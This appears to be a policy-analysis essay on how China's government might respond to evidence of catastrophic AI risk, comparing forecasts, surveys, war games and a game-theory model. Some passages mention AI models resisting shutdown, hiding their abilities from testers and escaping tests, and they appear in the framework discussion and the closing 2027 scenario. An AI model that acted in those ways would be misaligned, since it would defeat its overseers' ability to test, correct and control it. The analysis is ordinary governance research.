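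Diplomacy explains much of the timing. Beijing agreed to the incident channel during a state visit, Xi repeated his line about human control at a summit, and the legislature quickly ratified an organisation that China leads. Diplomacy also helps explain the rejection of Amodei's essay, because China wanted to be seen as a partner in governing AI rather than a country that others needed to contain. But the May guidelines were of little use abroad, and they were more specific than they needed to be if officials only wanted praise.

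All three motives were probably at work, but they led to different levels of action. Officials gave an order where they saw a threat to China's technology, issued guidance on the danger from Chinese models, and responded to shared risks mainly with statements. This pattern is based on a handful of cases, and one new rule on testing could change it.

A more generous explanation for the mild response to safety concerns is that the evidence was still mild. A test environment had failed and a website had been broken into, and neither incident had hurt anyone in China. A government that took the risk seriously could reasonably have issued guidance and waited for more information. The American government did not stop development in response to the same events either.

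Beijing's reaction in 2026 is therefore modest evidence against the view that it will act early on argument or test results alone. The evidence is only modest because a more frightening result might have prompted a stronger response. The year provides little evidence on whether Beijing will respond late and very hard or only with words and light rules, because forecasters on both sides would have predicted a year much like this one.

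## Forecasts, surveys and scenario exercises on China's response

Very few people have published a forecast of how Beijing would respond to a serious AI warning that specifies an event, a date and a probability. Most specialists describe Chinese policy and leave readers to infer what a frightening test result would change. Any account of the four main expectations (early action, late but drastic action, putting rivalry first, and public statements with light rules) is therefore partly a reconstruction, and some of the people whose arguments it uses might reject the position attributed to them.

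### Early action

Many statements by Chinese officials support this expectation, and *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), collects a dozen examples. MIRI is an American nonprofit that wants an international agreement to stop the development of superintelligent AI, so it has a reason to look for signs that China would join one.

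At Davos in January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned that reckless competition among countries in AI would lead to a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that everybody ignores. In 2023 China's ambassador to the UN told the Security Council that mankind needed "the ability to press the stop button at critical moments". On a panel with US Senator Bernie Sanders in April 2026, the scientist Zeng Yi said nobody had a practical way to make superintelligence safe enough.

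MIRI does not predict that Beijing would act early. To do so, China's leaders would also need a motive. Thorbecke suggests that Xi's interest in maintaining order could provide one, though she sees it mainly as an opening for talks. The leaders would also have the means to act. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* describes a national system, known as "One Plan, Three Systems", that has assigned emergency responsibilities in advance and let the state move resources quickly since the early 2000s.

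The best reply is that Beijing already feels in control. Remler (2026), in *Red Lines*, a study for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington, calls China's AI rules "an instrument of political control" and not safety rules in the Western sense. Remler notes that the party dislikes independent centres of power but is eager to spread AI, which suggests great confidence in its controls. Such confident leaders would see little need to stop early.

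The tests that Chinese regulators use support part of this. China Media Project found that sample questions for testing chatbots classify efforts to preserve the culture of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority, as "undermining national unity". A regulator using such questions would detect a forbidden opinion long before it detected a model that hid its abilities. But Remler wrote three months before Framework 3.0, which lists a fault unrelated to ideology, models that resist shutdown.

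MIRI's examples also have a weakness. Seven of the twelve come from the Chinese government or from a declaration it signed, and all seven were aimed at least partly at foreigners. None of them commits China to act alone if one of its own models turns out to be dangerous.

A narrower expectation, that Beijing would act early on evidence of a threat to public order, is easier to defend. Thorbecke (2026) argues in *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China* that Beijing worries less about rogue agents than about people using AI to tear society apart. In September a Californian security company, Calif, simulated a major breach of WeChat, the app on which much of daily life in China depends. WeChat's owner, Tencent, has since reduced the risk. An official could take that demonstration seriously without believing that machines might escape human control.

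### Late, and then very hard

CNAS's *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), by Bill Drexel and Caleb Withers, gives reasons to expect a delayed response. Drexel and Withers see an "outsized likelihood" that an AI catastrophe would start in China because of the party's push to speed up AI, its "track record of authoritarian crisis mismanagement", and its censorship of information about accidents. They cite COVID-19 and a history of industrial disasters. They also argue that countries slightly behind in a technology race accept the greatest risks to catch up.

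CNAS had been making this argument for some time. CNAS (2023) warned that Beijing's wish to hasten progress had invited disaster before.

Drexel and Withers explain why Beijing might respond late, but others predict that it would then act drastically. In The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), Lily Kuo of the New York Times imagines a simple answer to a rogue AI, which is to "pull the plug, impose an internet blackout and haul in those responsible". The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026) reports a more cautious view from Lian Jye Su of the research group Omdia, who thinks that central control over infrastructure and business may leave China better placed than the United States to respond to an AI disaster.

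Each half of this expectation has problems. Beijing does not always act late. It closed Wuhan when the official death toll was 17, and it stopped approving nuclear plants after an accident in another country. A country can also have more accidents than others and still react quickly to a warning from abroad.

Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment warns that neither the Chinese nor the American government appears ready for a real loss-of-control incident. Shutting down an open-weight model in China would not stop copies abroad.

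### Rivalry first

Su also makes the shortest case for this view, calling AI a "core sovereignty capability" that Beijing won't put at risk after years of catching up with the United States. Johnson (2025) makes the case at length in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, published by the Jamestown Foundation. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence.

Johnson argues that China wants both to spread AI through its economy and to achieve AGI as a "sovereign capability", and expects each to help the other. He disputes the common view that the Chinese government cares only about practical uses of AI. He traces AGI from a research aim in a 2017 plan, through an institute that the city of Beijing founded in 2020, to a State Council plan of August 2025 with targets for 2027, 2030 and 2035. A government with that goal would naturally ask who benefits from a warning about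 catastrophic AI risk.

Chinese state media criticized an essay in which Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) counted 12 mentions of China in the essay and quoted a Chinese technology commentator who called its claims "hostile" and "groundless".

Some of Johnson's evidence is weak. He writes that a 2018 speech by Xi presupposed an ambition to build AGI, even though Xi did not use the term. He also cites competitions in Inner Mongolia and Anhui, where teams could win local financing or subsidies. The competitions may show only that provincial officials had picked up a fashionable, loosely defined phrase.

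The more important objection is that wanting AGI doesn't determine what leaders would do if they learned they could not control it. A system that nobody controls would be useless as a sovereign capability. Johnson himself expects Beijing to combine higher targets with rules to keep frontier work "safe, reliable, and controllable". Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI (The News International gives his affiliation as "Concordia University", probably by mistake) sees "more common ground than people might assume" between the slowdown essay and Chinese policy.

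Rivalry may also matter less as China catches up. The Carnegie Endowment finds that Beijing uses technology for growth when it feels technologically weak and tightens control when it feels strong. If this pattern holds, Beijing would respond more strictly to the same evidence once Chinese models had closed the gap. But the pattern is hard to use for prediction because it depends on how strong Xi feels, and the measures of the gap available to him conflict.

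### Words and light rules

Several specialists in DigiChina's forum on Xi's Shanghai speech doubted that it would change much for companies. Xiaomeng Lu noted that China still places only "modest requirements" on the underlying models and mostly regulates how people use them. Lu wrote that whether action would follow the speech "remains to be seen". Rebecca Arcesati could not tell whether the reported talks about restricting open models came from concern about the models' behaviour or about leaks of Chinese know-how.

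Beijing also has economic reasons to avoid strict AI rules. The five-year plan relies on AI for growth, and local governments attract AI businesses with funding and cheaper rent. Kendra Schaefer argued in the forum that cheap open models give China a rare chance to make other countries dependent on its technology. Strict rules on releasing models could waste that chance.

Unlike the doubters, Schaefer expected stricter limits on what companies may release, as well as more testing. Leia Wang describes Chinese regulation as a series of steps, including a register of algorithms in place since 2022 and a shift in focus in 2026 from what AI says to what it does. Companies may therefore face real constraints without a major new law.

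Beijing has also shown that it will hurt a prized private company when it feels threatened. In November 2020, after Jack Ma publicly criticised financial regulation, regulators stopped the stock market launch of Ant Group, the financial technology firm he founded, shortly before trading was due to begin. The light rules of 2026 are therefore weak evidence of how Beijing would respond to a shock, although the shock in Ant's case was a challenge to the state's authority over finance rather than a loss of life.

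### Why the same epidemics support opposite forecasts

People with very different expectations of Beijing draw on the same epidemics. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* counts public health incidents among the emergencies that China's system has handled. Drexel and Withers cite COVID-19 as an example of mismanagement. The Carnegie Endowment (2020) essay on the outbreak concludes that the Chinese system is too bureaucratic, often puts political criteria above expert information, and reflexively suppresses unauthorised communication.

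These accounts mostly describe different weeks of the same events. In both SARS and COVID-19, officials suppressed warnings for a period, and then the central government mobilised the country. Whether people expect delay or decisive action on AI depends on which period they think the response to AI evidence would resemble. That disagreement turns on whether the evidence would reach Xi directly and whether he would find it as convincing as a spreading virus, which more detail about the epidemics won't settle.

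### What surveys say

Drexel and Withers cite a 2022 survey by the polling company Ipsos in which China was the country most optimistic about AI. About 78 per cent of Chinese respondents agreed that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 35 per cent of Americans. Ipsos interviewed roughly 1,000 people online in each of the two countries, and its Chinese sample was more urban, educated and affluent than China's population.

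The survey question was about products, and respondents answered it before ChatGPT existed. Somebody who likes a translation app may still want the government to stop an AI model that attacks hospitals. Still, the result suggests that Chinese officials face little public pressure to act before something goes wrong. Optimism might fade quickly after an accident. Pride in high-speed rail did not protect the railway ministry from public anger after the Wenzhou crash.

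Self-censorship probably matters little when people say whether they like AI products. It could matter a great deal if a pollster asked whether the government was letting companies take dangerous risks. One way around this is a list experiment. Half of the respondents see three harmless statements and report only how many they agree with. The other half see the same three plus a sensitive one, such as "the government allows AI to develop too fast". Then

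share who agree with the sensitive statement = average count with four statements − average count with three

If the averages were 1.6 and 1.3, about 30 per cent of respondents would agree with the sensitive statement, but no individual would have revealed their view of it. Nobody seems to have published a list experiment on AI risk in China.

Good polls of AI researchers in China about extreme risk are also hard to find. The prominent scientists who give warnings are not a random sample of those researchers, and most Chinese engineers have never signed an open letter about AI risk.

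*How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates a personal blog post by Liu Shengyu, who writes low-level code for DeepSeek. Liu argued that slowing down, or even sabotaging his own company's training, would achieve nothing because other companies would carry on. He also said he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share advanced AI cheaply with everyone. He broke off a comparison between a rich AI future and communism because he feared the post would not get past the censors. The post went viral, so his views may be common, but it is one engineer's opinion, and he openly left part of it out.

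### War games and who plays China

Crisis exercises could in principle show how Chinese leaders would choose under pressure, but most exercises about advanced AI focus on American choices. The largest series comes from RAND, an American research organisation. Girven reports 52 two-hour runs of nine scenarios, with more than 1,400 hours of play in total, which implies about 13 players per run.

In RAND's exercises, players act as the US president's senior national security advisers and must recommend a response to an AI crisis. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, report on four runs of a scenario called "Robot Insurgency". Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), also in *Infinite Potential*, used the same format for a scenario called "Two Moonshots". Because all the players act as American officials, Beijing's moves presumably come from the script, so they show what the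 designers consider plausible.

*Responding to the Unknown* describes a similar exercise from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank in California. Players received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI laboratory, then signs of foreign interference, and then hints that China might have achieved AGI. The exercise treated China as a complication in a crisis that others had to manage.

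Other games do have participants play Chinese officials. *How AI could make wars go nuclear* recounts a game by the Hoover Institution at Stanford in which an AI-enabled defence system pushed a crisis over Taiwan towards war. The article's author played a Chinese general, and congressional-style staffers and China specialists played the general's senior colleagues in a Washington conference room. Their choices may have been sensible, but they risked neither their careers nor their freedom, and no subordinate was hiding bad news from them.

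In Intelligence Rising, a tabletop game about the AI race, teams play leading companies and governments such as China's and America's. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), the game's developers found that a race usually develops, and that companies stress safety when talking to governments but often neglect it internally. Governments that believe they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying its AI. This fits the rivalry-first view. It also raises the possibility, missing from the other expectations, that Beijing would respond to evidence of dangerous American AI by attacking it.

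### A model of when evidence would change the choice

RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* uses game theory to reason more explicitly about rivalry between China and the United States. It starts with a Prisoner's Dilemma in which both economies would grow most if the two countries cooperated. But each country does better by choosing sabotage, whatever its rival does, so both choose it. Later versions add powerful new weapons, repeated rounds and pre-emptive strikes, all of which make the situation less stable. The final version adds the risk of catastrophe.

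A simpler version, with invented numbers, shows what credible evidence would have to change. The table gives China's payoff before anybody worries about catastrophe.

| | United States holds back | United States races |
|---|---|---|
| China holds back | 3 | 1 |
| China races | 4 | 2 |

Racing earns China 1 point more in either column. Now suppose Beijing learns that a catastrophe would cost it 20 points. If China's racing adds *p* to the probability of catastrophe, holding back is better when

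20 × *p* > 1, or *p* > 5 percentage points

If the United States holds back, China's racing might add 10 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe, and China should hold back too. If the United States is racing, American models might cause a catastrophe whatever China does, so China's racing might add only 2 points. In that case, China should keep racing even if it fully believes the evidence.

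The calculation also suggests that Beijing should care more about evidence that Chinese models are dangerous than about evidence that AI in general is dangerous. If a model in Shenzhen is likely to cause a disaster in China, Chinese restraint removes much of the risk no matter what American companies do. Real leaders may not reason this way, and they could only roughly estimate the probabilities.

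### How far to trust the forecasts

Nearly all of these forecasts, games and models come from outside China, and many come from organisations with a policy to promote. MIRI wants a halt, and CNAS wants the United States to keep its lead. Either organisation could, without being dishonest, notice mostly the evidence that supports its position.

Outsiders can also miss things because of language. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, whom Thorbecke cites, argues that many people in the West underestimate China's progress towards self-improving AI, partly because Chinese researchers use different terms for it. People inside China know more, but they cannot freely publish predictions that the leadership would handle a disaster badly.

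A record of past predictions would help more than better credentials. Forecasts are commonly scored with the Brier score, (*f* − *o*)², where *f* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If Schaefer had put the chance of new testing rules within a year at 70 per cent, she would score 0.09 if they came and 0.49 if they did not. Always saying 50 per cent scores 0.25, so a skilled forecaster should average well below that over many questions. Hardly anyone has published enough numerical forecasts about Chinese AI policy to be scored.

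The expectations can at least be specific enough for events to prove them wrong. Suppose the CAC confirms in 2027 that a Chinese model escaped from a test but harmed nobody.

| Expectation | Likely response within six months |
|---|---|
| Early action | Compulsory tests for escape, or a halt to that model |
| Late, then hard | Guidance now, and a halt only after serious harm |
| Rivalry first | Secrecy about the fault, and limits only if they don't help the United States |
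| Words and light rules | A speech or a revised framework |

Compulsory tests would be evidence for the first expectation, and unusual secrecy would be evidence for the third. The second and fourth predict almost the same response to a harmless escape, so it would be hard to tell which was right until an AI accident killed people in China.
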